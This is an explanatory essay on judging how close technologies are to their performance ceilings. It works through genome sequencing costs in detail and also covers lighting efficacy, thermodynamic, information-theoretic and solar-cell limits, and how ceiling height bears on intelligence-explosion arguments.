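# How Far a Technology Is from Its Performance Ceiling, with Genome Sequencing as the Worked Case

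## What a performance ceiling is and why its height matters

A performance ceiling is the best value that a stated measure of a technology can reach, such as the most light a lamp can give per watt of electricity. When the measure is a cost, the best value is the lowest one, usually called a floor. Forecasters care about ceilings because many technologies improve exponentially for long periods, by roughly the same factor every year, and anyone who extends such a trend has to make an assumption about where it will stop.

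People have long argued about this, lately mostly over AI. One camp holds that all exponential growth eventually flattens. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the textbook example of bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of their dish. In the discussion of *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author complains that forecasters who draw only the climbing part of the curve leave out half the model. The other camp agrees that growth flattens but considers the point nearly useless. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes that no process grows forever but argues that growth need not stop at the moment somebody analyses it. Its examples include solar power forecasters who predicted year after year that deployment would level off, while it kept growing at the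 same rate.

Both camps can be right. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law of ever denser chips is named, held both positions. *No exponential is forever* (Moore, 2003) adds in the rest of its title that "forever" can be delayed. The two camps disagree about the height at which the curve levels off, and neither slogan specifies it. One commenter under the LessWrong post remarked that it matters a lot whether the curve approaches 1 or 10^100.

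### Headroom, orders of magnitude and S-curves

Headroom is the ceiling divided by today's value. For a cost, it is today's price divided by the floor. These ratios can be enormous, so it is convenient to count them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or in doublings. Since 2^3.3 is about 10, each order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 halvings for a cost. A technology that can still improve by a factor of 10^12 has about 40 doublings left.

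| Headroom | Orders of magnitude | Doublings left | Years left at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 10^12 | 12 | 40 | 80 |

The years in the last column assume a steady pace right up to the ceiling, but growth usually slows before then. It more often follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, and is usually modelled with the logistic function. Total cases in an epidemic, for example, multiply while almost everyone can still be infected, then grow more slowly as fewer people are left to infect. Early on, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Under the logistic function, a quantity at one percent of its ceiling is only one percent below the exponential it has been following. So the objection that a trend "is really an S-curve" changes a forecast a great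 deal when the ceiling is three doublings away, but hardly at all, perhaps for decades, when it is forty doublings away.

The same arithmetic shows how accurate an estimate of a ceiling has to be. An error of one order of magnitude moves the end of the trend by 3.3 doublings. That would change few plans if the ceiling was estimated to be forty doublings away, but if the estimate was 3.3, the technology could already be at its ceiling or have twice as many doublings left as estimated.

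Technologies in use today are at very different distances from their ceilings. Magnus Vinding argues in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that many key technologies have little room left to improve. He quotes the physicist Tom Murphy's observation that electric motors, pumps and power transmission often run at around 90 percent efficiency, which leaves room for a factor of 1.1, or about a seventh of a doubling. A commenter called the list cherry-picked, noting that heat pumps deliver about four units of heat per unit of electricity, against a theoretical limit of about thirty when it is 10°C colder outside than in, and that machines that crush rock are only about 1 percent efficient. Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to be representative. The commenter's argument seems stronger, but neither mentions that a motor's efficiency cannot pass 100 percent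 by definition, so gains on that measure were bound to run out early, whereas a motor's price has no such built-in limit.

### Physical limits, design limits and practical ceilings

The "limit" of a technology can mean any of three things, as the example of a lamp illustrates. Lamps are usually measured by their luminous efficacy, in lumens per watt. The lumen is a unit of light weighted by how strongly the human eye responds to it.

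A physical limit follows from the laws of nature and holds for every possible device that does the task. The eye responds most strongly to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, and a lamp that turned all its power into that colour would give 683 lumens per watt, the most any lamp can give. But it would make everything in the room look green. For light that people accept as white, Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculated a limit of 250 to 370 lumens per watt for a source that wastes nothing on wavelengths the eye barely sees. The figure depends on how much of the red and blue ends of the spectrum one is willing to lose. Murphy also mentions an earlier calculation in which four exactly chosen wavelengths reach 408 lumens per watt with good colour, although the colour becomes unacceptable once the strengths of the four sources typically stray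 by a tenth from the design. The limit therefore depends on the task, and it is lower for white light than for light whose colour doesn't matter.

A design limit applies only to devices that work on the same principle. An incandescent bulb heats a filament until it glows, and the filament gives off most of its energy as infrared radiation. At 2,800 kelvin, a typical filament temperature, Murphy calculates 15 lumens per watt, with only 6 percent of the radiation in the visible band. The figure rises with temperature to a peak of 96 lumens per watt at 6,640 kelvin, but no filament would stay solid at that temperature. The light-emitting diode, or LED, works on a different principle, so it has a different design limit. In the common white type, a phosphor coating converts part of a blue diode's light into other colours, and for this type the US Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020)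 gives 255 lumens per watt. The department calls that figure a "practical limit", but it is a design limit in the sense used here because it applies to only one architecture.

The practical ceiling is lower still, because it is the best value attainable after accounting for the cost of materials, labour, energy and every other step of the process. In an earlier fact sheet, the US Department of Energy (2016) put the best LED devices of the time at 160 to 170 lumens per watt, but complete fixtures using them at only 125 to 135, because a fixture's power supply and optics lose energy and light. The department thought a target of above 200 was achievable for fixtures, compared with the 255 for the bare device. That is an engineering target rather than a full practical ceiling, because it doesn't account for whether anyone would pay for the last few lumens.

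Confusing these limits can make a forecast too high or too low. A forecaster who took the glowing body's limit of 96 lumens per watt for the physical limit would have set the ceiling for white light too low by a factor of about 2.6 to 4, and LEDs have since exceeded 96 lumens per watt. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar history for airspeed records. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their own limits, and then a better kind of engine took over. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h with the ramjet because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster, so this was a practical ceiling that money could have raised.

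According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil builds a much larger claim on this pattern, that each individual technology flattens into an S-curve while technological progress overall keeps growing exponentially. The first half of this claim is a fair description of design limits. The second half requires a supply of new principles, and physical limits bound what any of those can achieve on a given task. The opposite error is to read a physical limit as a forecast, since kitchen lighting, for example, will never reach the limit of 683 lumens per watt.

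### How laboratories read a genome

The distance to the floor is much less obvious for genome sequencing than for lamps. The draft of the first human genome took about 13 years and some $3 billion, while Future Timeline's *First benchtop $100 genome system* (2026) reports on a machine that Element Biosciences designed to sequence a whole genome for $100. Whether that price is close to the floor depends on what the machines physically do. DNA is a string of four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about 3.2 billion pairs of them, with one base of each pair on each strand. Most machines can't read nearly that much DNA in one piece, so laboratories break it into fragments, read those, and use software to put them in order. Fragments land unevenly across the genome and single readings contain errors, so laboratories typically read each position 30 times on average.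 This 30x coverage is the usual standard for a human genome and requires reading about 100 billion bases in total.

The dominant method is sequencing by synthesis. *The Current Status and Future Outlook for Genomic Technologies* (Ronaghi and Fisher, 2011) describes how Illumina's machines do it. Fragments of about 400 bases stick to the surface of a small chamber, where an enzyme copies each one into a cluster of thousands of identical strands. A polymerase, the type of enzyme that copies DNA in living cells, then builds a matching strand along each template. The machine supplies bases that carry a coloured dye, one colour per letter, and a chemical stopper that lets only one base attach at a time. A camera photographs several hundred million clusters at once, the colour of each spot gives the letter, and a chemical step removes the dye and stopper before the next cycle. After 100 to 150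 cycles, the machine can turn the fragment round and read it from the other end. Nanopore sequencing uses no dyes, camera or copying. A voltage drives a current of dissolved salt through a tiny pore in a membrane. As a single strand of DNA passes through the pore, the bases inside obstruct the current by an amount that depends on which bases they are. Software converts the changing current into letters. Limits that come from photographing coloured spots are therefore design limits of the optical method and do not apply to nanopores, which have their own problems with noise and speed.

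### Singularity-like outcomes

The height of a ceiling matters most in arguments about a technological singularity. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and Vernor Vinge later called it a singularity. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that the term comes from mathematics, where it refers to a quantity whose growth rate goes to infinity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that people who expect a singularity this century define it very differently.

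Any finite ceiling rules out a singularity in the literal sense of infinite progress. A singularity-like outcome is a weaker and more useful idea. It is a period in which progress speeds itself up until change is far faster than any seen before, even if progress later stops at a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who models these explosions expects a real quantity to become infinite. He says they claim that runaway growth could describe a substantial part of the path well. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, that part may be brief and still cover a very large range of capability.

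Ord illustrates this with a toy case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the process ends after a little over three and a half years. If the ceiling is 10^12 times the starting level, about 37 more doublings follow the first three, all within the next six months. No real cycle of design and manufacture could keep halving its length, so a process of this kind has limits on its speed as well as its height. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) likewise argues that the gains from AI progress will be smaller if the limits are close, and could be extreme if they are very high.

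A high ceiling leaves room for an explosion but does not start one. The gains also have to feed back into the rate of progress, and a cheaper genome does little to speed up the design of the next sequencing machine. *Life Before Earth* (2013) lists the speed of DNA sequencing among the fast exponential trends that gave rise to talk of a singularity. Its objection that a trend within a single technology cannot support such a prediction seems right.

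Theodore Modis, who works with S-curves, offers a more direct challenge and doubts that any runaway is under way. A list of 28 turning points in the history of the universe was part of the evidence for accelerating change. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) argues that the runaway trend should have produced five more by now, but none has appeared. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a turning point, which is largely a matter of judgement. The missing turning points are also evidence about the current pace of change, from which we can infer little about how much a particular technology can still improve.

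### The order of the estimate

Estimating that headroom takes five steps. The order matters, because a poorly chosen measure spoils everything that comes after it.

1. Choose the measure and fix today's value.
2. Bound the ceiling from physics and from working examples, natural or artificial.
3. Turn that bound into a price somebody could actually attain.
4. Test what the shape of the past curve can add.
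5. Check the result against earlier estimates of ceilings and how they turned out.

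## Choosing a measure and fixing today's value

The first step is to choose a measure, because a technology has a different ceiling on each one. People measure sequencing by cost per genome, cost per base, bases read per second and error rate. Cost per genome includes work done once per sample, such as preparing the DNA, so it can't fall below the cost of that work however cheap reading becomes. Cost per base can go lower, because a laboratory can spread the preparation cost over more bases by reading the same sample more times. A laboratory can increase its bases per second without limit by buying more machines, so a ceiling on speed is only useful for a single machine or a single pore.

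The Phred score expresses error rates on a scale where each ten-point increase means a tenfold lower chance that a base is wrong. Q20 is one error in a hundred, and Q60 is one in a million. Reading the same DNA repeatedly lowers the error rate but costs money, so a cost target means little without a quality target.

The right measure also depends on the use. *Sequencing Costs*, a price guide for people planning experiments, recommends cost per read for measuring how active genes are, and cost per billion bases for whole genomes. Its rule of thumb is that one long read of 10,000 bases is worth a hundred pairs of 100-base reads. Those short reads contain twice as many bases in total, so cost per base would undervalue the long read by a factor of two.

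The price of a human genome at 30x coverage is a good measure for the worked case. Specifying the coverage fixes the amount of data and, more loosely, the quality. People also buy genomes at this coverage, and the price record goes back to 2001.

### What the NHGRI series counts

The record comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded large sequencing centres and collected their costs, at first every six months and later every quarter. It includes labour, administration, utilities, reagents and other consumables, overheads, sequencing machines (with their price spread over three years), initial data processing and submission of the data to a public database. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, the management of individual projects, computing equipment and all later analysis, including finding where a person's genome differs from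 the reference and what the differences mean.

The cost per genome is a calculated figure, and for most of the series nobody was sequencing human genomes to the standard used in the calculation. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains that the centres reported their average spending per megabase (million bases) of raw sequence across everything they were sequencing, which in the early years included the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin. NHGRI then multiplied the cost per megabase by 3,000, the approximate size of the human genome in megabases, and by the coverage it thought necessary.

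NHGRI changed that coverage twice. Until October 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads 500 to 600 bases at a time, and NHGRI assumed 6x. For a single report in January 2008, based on machines from the company 454, it assumed 10x. Since April 2008 it has assumed 30x, because the newer machines produce reads of only 75 to 150 bases, which are harder to put in order. The amount of raw sequence counted as one genome therefore rose from 18,000 megabases to 90,000 within six months.

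The change alters the headline figure by a factor of five. Between September 2001 and 2022, the cost of a genome fell about 180,000-fold, while the cost of a raw base fell about 900,000-fold. The larger figure is the better measure of how cheaply machines read DNA, but the smaller one is better for the cost of a usable genome because it accounts for short reads being less useful.

The dog genome gives a rough check on the calculation. NHGRI estimated that sequencing a human-sized genome cost $13.8 million in October 2005, but the dog genome, which is about the same size and was published that year, cost about $30 million. Part of the gap is because the dog project ran over a longer period, so some of its sequencing was done earlier, when it was more expensive. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a series where the cost halves more than seventeen times.

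### Three phases

The series has three phases with very different speeds. The number of halvings in a phase is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of starting cost to final cost, and the halving time is the length of the phase divided by that number. In the first phase, for example, the cost fell 13.3-fold, or 3.7 halvings, in 6.1 years.

| Phase | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time per genome | Halving time per raw base |
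|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 15-fold | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |

NHGRI's graphs include a line for Moore's law, with a doubling every two years. Sequencing was slightly ahead of that pace in the first phase, far ahead in the second and behind it in the third. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data notes, but adjusting them would add less than one halving over the two decades.

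The last value in the table corrects the $562 that Wetterstrand and LoTempio print for May 2022. That figure would make the third halving time 2.8 years. From May 2016 onwards, however, their costs per genome don't match their costs per megabase. The megabase cost for that month, $0.013, implies about $1,170 per genome, but the printed figure is $4,046. The next two rows repeat the values for July and October 2015. Deleting these three values and moving the later ones up makes the two tables agree again and places $562 in August 2021. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* and HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (2023) both use NHGRI's data and give $525 for 2022, which fits the megabase cost for May of that year.

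The correction shortens the halving time by only about a month, but without it the printed table shows the price of a genome tripling in 2016, which never happened. The quarterly values are also noisy. In the corrected series, a genome cost $851 in February 2021 and $454 three months later. The halving time for the third phase is 2.9 years if the phase ends in February and 2.3 years if it ends in May, so it isn't worth quoting to more than one significant figure.

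### Prices in 2026

NHGRI's series stops in 2022, and later figures come mostly from companies that sell sequencing products. In February 2026 Illumina (2026) launched TruPath Genome at a list price of $395. On 20 October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), whose machines read DNA on a spinning silicon wafer, announced new consumables that it says make a $60 human genome possible at 30x. Using the $395 figure as the next point on the curve would give a halving time of about nine years since 2022, while using the $60 figure would give one of about 17 months.

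The two companies' prices cover different costs, and neither matches what NHGRI counted. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which runs Ultima's machine, describes the $60 as "raw sequencing reagent cost". A laboratory also has to pay its staff, prepare the DNA and buy the machine. Ultima Genomics (2026) asks $1.25 million for its larger model and claims it can sequence 60,000 genomes a year. Spreading that price over three years, as NHGRI would, adds about $7 per genome if the machine is always full, but about $70, more than the reagents, if it runs at a tenth of capacity.

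Illumina's $395 covers all consumables, plus the analysis that NHGRI left out. It also buys a better genome, because TruPath tracks which reads came from neighbouring parts of the same long molecule. This helps with repetitive regions and shows which variants a person inherited together. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* gives a current price of around $200 for whole-genome sequencing in general.

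Independent laboratories are a better guide, and a few publish their rates. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center charges outside customers $3,688 for a wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads with its slowest service. Ultima Genomics (2025) advertised an $80 genome in February 2025 at $0.24 per million reads, which implies about 333 million reads per genome. At that rate a wafer holds 30 to 36 genomes, and each costs the customer $102 to $123, excluding DNA preparation. That is about a quarter to a half more than the $80 Ultima advertised for wafers of this size. The $60 figure depends on newer wafers with twice the output, for which the Minnesota centre lists no rate.

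| Price or cost of a 30x genome | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $525 (NHGRI, 2022) | Reagents, labour, overheads, machines over three years | Quality control, alignment to a reference, finding variants |
| $60 (Ultima Genomics, October 2026) | Sequencing reagents | Machine, labour, DNA preparation, analysis |
| $102 to $123 (University of Minnesota Genomics Center, 2026) | Sequencing as a service for outside customers | DNA preparation and other services |
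| $395 (Illumina, February 2026) | All consumables, analysis | Machine, labour |

The Minnesota rate comes closest of these to continuing the NHGRI series, because a service price should cover staff and equipment as well as reagents. NHGRI also counted DNA preparation, so its figure would be somewhat higher. Most laboratories pay more than the Minnesota rate. *Sequencing Costs* gives $3 per billion bases as achievable on most leading machines in August 2025, or $270 for 90 billion bases. About $100 seems a fair round figure for the cheapest sequencing an outsider could buy in late 2026. That is less than one halving away from the vendor's figure of $60 for reagents alone.

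### Why the fall slowed after 2011

The cost fell unevenly in the third phase. It halved about every four years from October 2011 to April 2015, dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter, and then halved about every five years until 2022. A good explanation has to account for both the slow declines and the sudden drop.

One possible explanation for the slowdown is that the centres had finished switching to massively parallel machines, which photograph millions of DNA clusters at once. The evidence for this is strong. The cost per megabase fell 26-fold in the six months when the new machines entered the series, from $397 in October 2007 to $15 in April 2008, and a centre can make that switch only once. The machines were also young and improved quickly, which cut the cost of a genome another 175-fold by October 2011. The end of the switch explains well why a halving time of five months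 didn't last. It does little to explain why progress then became slower than it had been with the old Sanger machines, or why the cost fell threefold in the middle of 2015.

Market concentration accounts for more of that. NHGRI's figures are costs to the sequencing centres, so they include the suppliers' profit margins. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that Illumina's machines quickly dominated production, and that NHGRI dropped the two rival systems, 454 and SOLiD, from its reports at the start of 2013. They attribute the 2015 drop to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry as before but lowered costs by running many instruments in parallel.

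Users of the forum SEQanswers discussed the same steps in the curve at the time. In a thread by xyzzy123, AllSeq and others, the sequencing-services marketplace AllSeq wrote that Illumina had been raising its kit prices every April. It put the list price of a billion bases at $29 on Illumina's HiSeq 2500 and $7 on the HiSeq X. Another user objected that "artificial limitations" on the X Ten made it a poor guide to real sequencing costs. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the X's higher output would explain some of the fourfold gap. Still, one would expect a supplier without much competition to raise prices yearly and restrict the machine with the lower price per base.

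AllSeq also guessed that NHGRI had at first left the X Ten out of its figures. If so, part of the sudden drop is due to delayed reporting, and the true decline was steadier than the curve shows.

Competition returned in 2022, when, as GEN reported, Ultima came out of secrecy with almost $600 million in funding and said it could sequence a genome for $100. Illumina's price has fallen from $1,000 in 2015 to around $200, which fits the idea that it had room to cut. But even with the new competition, prices haven't returned to their earlier rate of decline. Ultima's advertised price fell from $100 in 2022 to $60 in October 2026, a halving time of about six years, or somewhat under four if measured from the later commercial launch. Market concentration probably kept prices higher than necessary, without being the only cause of the slowdown.

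A physical limit is the least supported explanation for the bend in the cost curve at 2011. Such a limit would also have prevented the 15-fold fall that followed, most of which the centres achieved with machines working on the same principle. Optical sequencing may still have been getting harder to improve as its makers used up the easy gains. The cost data are consistent with that, but they can't distinguish it from a supplier's reluctance to cut prices. On this evidence, the bend doesn't suggest that the floor was near.

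### How estimates go wrong at this step

The most quoted starting point for the fall in sequencing costs, $3 billion for the first human genome, is the budget of a whole research programme. NHGRI estimates that the draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. The American share of the programme was $2.7 billion, which also paid for mapping, the genomes of other species, new technology and work on bioethics. Starting a forecast from $3 billion instead of the September 2001 cost of $95 million per genome adds five halvings that never took place.

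Changes in quality are harder to spot because the word "genome" stays the same. The Human Genome Project assembled its sequence without a reference, and its finished version had fewer than one error in 100,000 bases. A typical modern genome is a draft that a laboratory compares with that reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". Accuracy scores aren't uniform either. NHGRI required Q20 for Sanger data but had no common standard for the newer machines and relied on the manufacturers' own scores.

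The most common mistake is probably treating a list price as a cost. DataHub gives NHGRI's figure of $525 for 2022, then says Illumina reached $200 a year later, as if the two belonged to one series. Much of that drop of more than 60 percent may come from differences in what the figures cover. Prices can also be well above cost. Michigan State University's *How much sequencing November 2021* (2021) lists rates from $10.68 to $45.68 per billion bases, while NHGRI's centres were spending about $6. For 90 billion bases, the university's customers would have paid at least $960, compared with a cost of about $540 at NHGRI's centres.

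Subsidies push figures the other way. NHGRI tries to allow for them, for instance when a university buys a machine for its sequencing centre. But its series leaves out one large public contribution, the reference genome, without which every later human genome would need more coverage and more work. This hardly affects the outlook for human DNA, since the reference is free to reuse, but the same price wouldn't apply to a species without one.

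Investors can also subsidise a price. A young company with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding can sell below cost for years to win customers from an established rival. There is no direct evidence that Ultima does this, but its announcement gives only a price, not the cost of making the reagents. Until the company publishes its costs, or sells at that price for years and makes a profit, $60 is better evidence of the price available to buyers than of the cost of sequencing a genome.

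## Bounding a ceiling from physics and from working examples

Once the measure is fixed, the next step is to place the ceiling between two numbers. Physics gives an upper bound, and a working example, or existence proof, gives a lower bound, because anything that already happens is possible. For white light, Murphy's calculation allows up to 370 lumens per watt, and the best LED devices had reached 170 by 2016, so the ceiling lies between those figures, which are a little over one doubling apart. When the measure is a cost, the limit is a floor, so physics gives the lower bound and the cheapest working example gives the upper bound.

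Most brackets are much wider. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports two estimates, based on basic physical constants, that Moore's law could continue for another 150 and 600 years. The chip industry's roadmap projected 10 to 20. Markov calls limits derived from physical constants loose and thinks reasonably tight ones are rare. A loose limit can still show that little room for improvement remains if today's technology is close to it. If today's technology is far below it, the limit mostly shows that the laws of nature won't be what stops progress soon.

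Every upper bound also rests on assumptions about the device and is only as reliable as those assumptions. The four bounds below are among the best known in engineering.

### Carnot's limit on heat engines

A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit the share that can become work. The modern derivation uses entropy, a measure of disorder whose total never decreases. When an amount of heat Q leaves a body at temperature T, the body loses entropy Q/T. If the engine draws heat Q_h from the hot side at temperature T_h and releases Q_c to the cold side at T_c, the cold side has to gain at least as much entropy as the hot side loses, so Q_c/T_c ≥ Q_h/T_h. The work is Q_h − Q_c, which gives

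efficiency = work / Q_h ≤ 1 − T_c/T_h

with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 600°C (873 K) and cooling water at 25°C (298 K), the limit is 1 − 298/873, or 66 percent. The choice of working fluid makes no difference, and neither does the quality of the machining.

An engine reaches this limit only if it runs infinitely slowly, because heat flows at a useful rate only across a temperature difference, and that flow creates entropy. A standard idealised model of an engine tuned for maximum power replaces T_c/T_h with its square root, which lowers the efficiency for the same two temperatures to 42 percent. So even a perfectly built power station would have a practical ceiling well below 66 percent.

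Engineers can raise the limit by making the hot side hotter. Gas at 1,500°C would raise it to 83 percent, but they would need materials that survive that heat. They can also avoid using heat altogether. A fuel cell turns the chemical energy of its fuel directly into electricity, so Carnot's formula doesn't apply to it, although the second law of thermodynamics still does. A heat pump is a heat engine run in reverse, and the same entropy argument gives its limit, T_h/(T_h − T_c). For a room at 20°C and outside air at 10°C, the limit is 293/10, or about thirty, which is the figure Vinding's critic cited.

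### Landauer's limit on erasing information

The physicist Rolf Landauer applied the same law to computers in 1961. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it was before, leaves it with only one possible state and no entropy. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, and at temperature T this means that they receive heat of at least

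E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. Markov reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. He describes chips of the time as using up to 100 watts, with fewer than a billion logic gates. A 100-watt chip with a billion gates and a 3 GHz clock would use about 3 × 10^-17 joules per gate in each clock cycle, roughly ten thousand times the limit.

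Cooling the chip reduces the minimum total energy only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space. At 4 K the chip's own limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. By Carnot's argument, this takes at least 74 joules of work for every joule removed, so even with an ideal refrigerator the total equals the room-temperature limit.

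Reversible computing escapes the limit because it erases no information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate returns enough bits to reconstruct its inputs, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy it must dissipate. But the machine has to carry the extra bits, and usually has to run its steps backwards at the end to clear them.

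Markov mentions superconducting circuits at 4 K that dissipated less energy than Landauer's threshold but apparently failed to scale to large sizes. Ordinary chips would gain little from reversible logic anyway, because 30 to 60 percent of their energy went into wires and the amplifiers along them. Landauer's limit is therefore a sound upper bound only for computers that erase their intermediate results, as nearly all do. A computer that didn't erase them would face other limits. Markov cites the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, under which faster computation requires more energy.

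### Shannon's limit on noisy channels

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how fast anyone can send information through a noisy channel, such as a telephone line or a radio link, without errors. For the most common type of random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available, in hertz) and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. An old telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power would add only about 3,000.

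Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below a channel's capacity, provided the sender may encode the data in very long blocks. He also proved that no code can prevent errors at rates above capacity. The upper bound and the existence proof meet at the same value, so the ceiling is known exactly, which almost never happens with other technologies.

The proof gave no practical recipe for the codes. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits, but engineers largely ignored them until the mid-1990s. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes one with a theoretical threshold within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit, which means it needs 0.1 percent more power than the limit. That figure assumes blocks of unlimited length.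 In simulations of a somewhat simpler code, with blocks of ten million bits and one wrong bit in a million, the gap was within 0.04 decibels, or about 0.9 percent more power. Blocks this long cause long delays, so telephone calls have to use shorter ones and stay further from the limit.

By that point, better codes could add almost no speed, but connections over the same copper wires kept getting faster. The 3,000 hertz in the example came from the telephone network, which passed on only the frequencies needed for speech. DSL equipment used a band hundreds of times wider and carried millions of bits per second. Shannon's formula still applied, but the larger bandwidth, B, raised the limit.

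### The Shockley-Queisser limit on solar cells

A solar cell absorbs photons, the particles of light, and each one can lift an electron in the semiconductor across the band gap, the minimum energy that the electron needs to move freely. Photons with less energy than the gap pass through unused. Those with more energy lose the excess as heat almost at once. A narrow gap therefore catches many photons but gets little energy from each, and a wide gap does the opposite. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the best compromise in 1961. Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, set out the five assumptions behind the result:

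1. The cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron.
3. The freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell.
4. Electrons that fall back across the gap do so only by emitting light.
5. The electrical contacts are perfect.

Even a cell that met all five would lose some energy by emitting light, because a material that absorbs light at a given energy also emits light at that energy. Shockley and Queisser treated the sun as a simple glowing body and calculated a maximum efficiency of 30 percent. With the spectrum that reaches the ground, the maximum is about 33 percent. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) gives 33.7 percent, for a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts.

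The limit is lower for silicon, which most solar panels use. In silicon, an electron often falls back by passing its energy to another electron, which loses it as heat. This process, Auger recombination, breaks the fourth assumption, and purifying the silicon does not remove it. *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) cites a calculation by Richter and colleagues that puts the limit at 29.4 percent. That figure applies to a cell 110 micrometres thick, with ideal light trapping and no shading from metal contacts, according to *Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019). It also assumes silicon without added impurities. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) included the impurities that engineers add to make the material conduct, and obtained 28.73 percent.

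Silicon solar cells are now close to their theoretical efficiency limit of 29.4 percent. PV Tech's *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency* reports that the Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented a cell in September 2026 with an efficiency of 28.29 percent, certified by a German institute. According to Solarserver's *Photovoltaik* (2026), this was the company's third record of the year and 96.2 percent of the theoretical limit. Efficiency can therefore rise by only another factor of 1.04. When the 2015 calculation appeared, the best cell of comparable design had only recently reached 25.6 percent, so manufacturers have since closed about 70 percent of the gap to the limit.

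Tandem cells have exceeded the single-junction limit by stacking two semiconductors with different band gaps. The top layer, often a perovskite (a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films), absorbs the energetic photons, and the silicon below absorbs many of those that pass through. Less energy is lost as heat because each photon's energy is closer to the band gap of the layer that absorbs it. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* reports that figure as the record as of July 2026 and gives a theoretical limit of up to 43 percent. A competitor has since reached 35.24 percent, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026). Because a different manufacturer made this cell and a different institute certified it, a measuring error is unlikely to explain the first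 result.

A third layer raises the limit again, but the cells built so far are less efficient than the best tandem. Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells* reports 30.02 percent for a cell with two perovskite layers on silicon, which is only a little above the best plain silicon cell. The first cell of this type, in 2018, reached 13 percent, and the developers of the new one see potential "well above 40%". A new design with a higher ceiling often starts out below the mature one it may replace, so its early results are a poor guide to its eventual performance.

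### Working examples from nature

A working example can bound a ceiling without any theory of how it works. The best existing machine is always one such example, but it proves only that the headroom is at least 1. Natural examples are more informative when they outperform machines, because they show that machines have room to improve. Before 1903, birds were proof that powered heavier-than-air flight was possible. People use the human brain in the same way in arguments about computing.

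Flight also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. AI Impacts (2020), a research project that compares the work of engineers with that of evolution, collected figures for two animals and ten machines on weight times distance per unit of energy and on distance alone per unit of energy.

| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
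| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3 | 240 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered aircraft) | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
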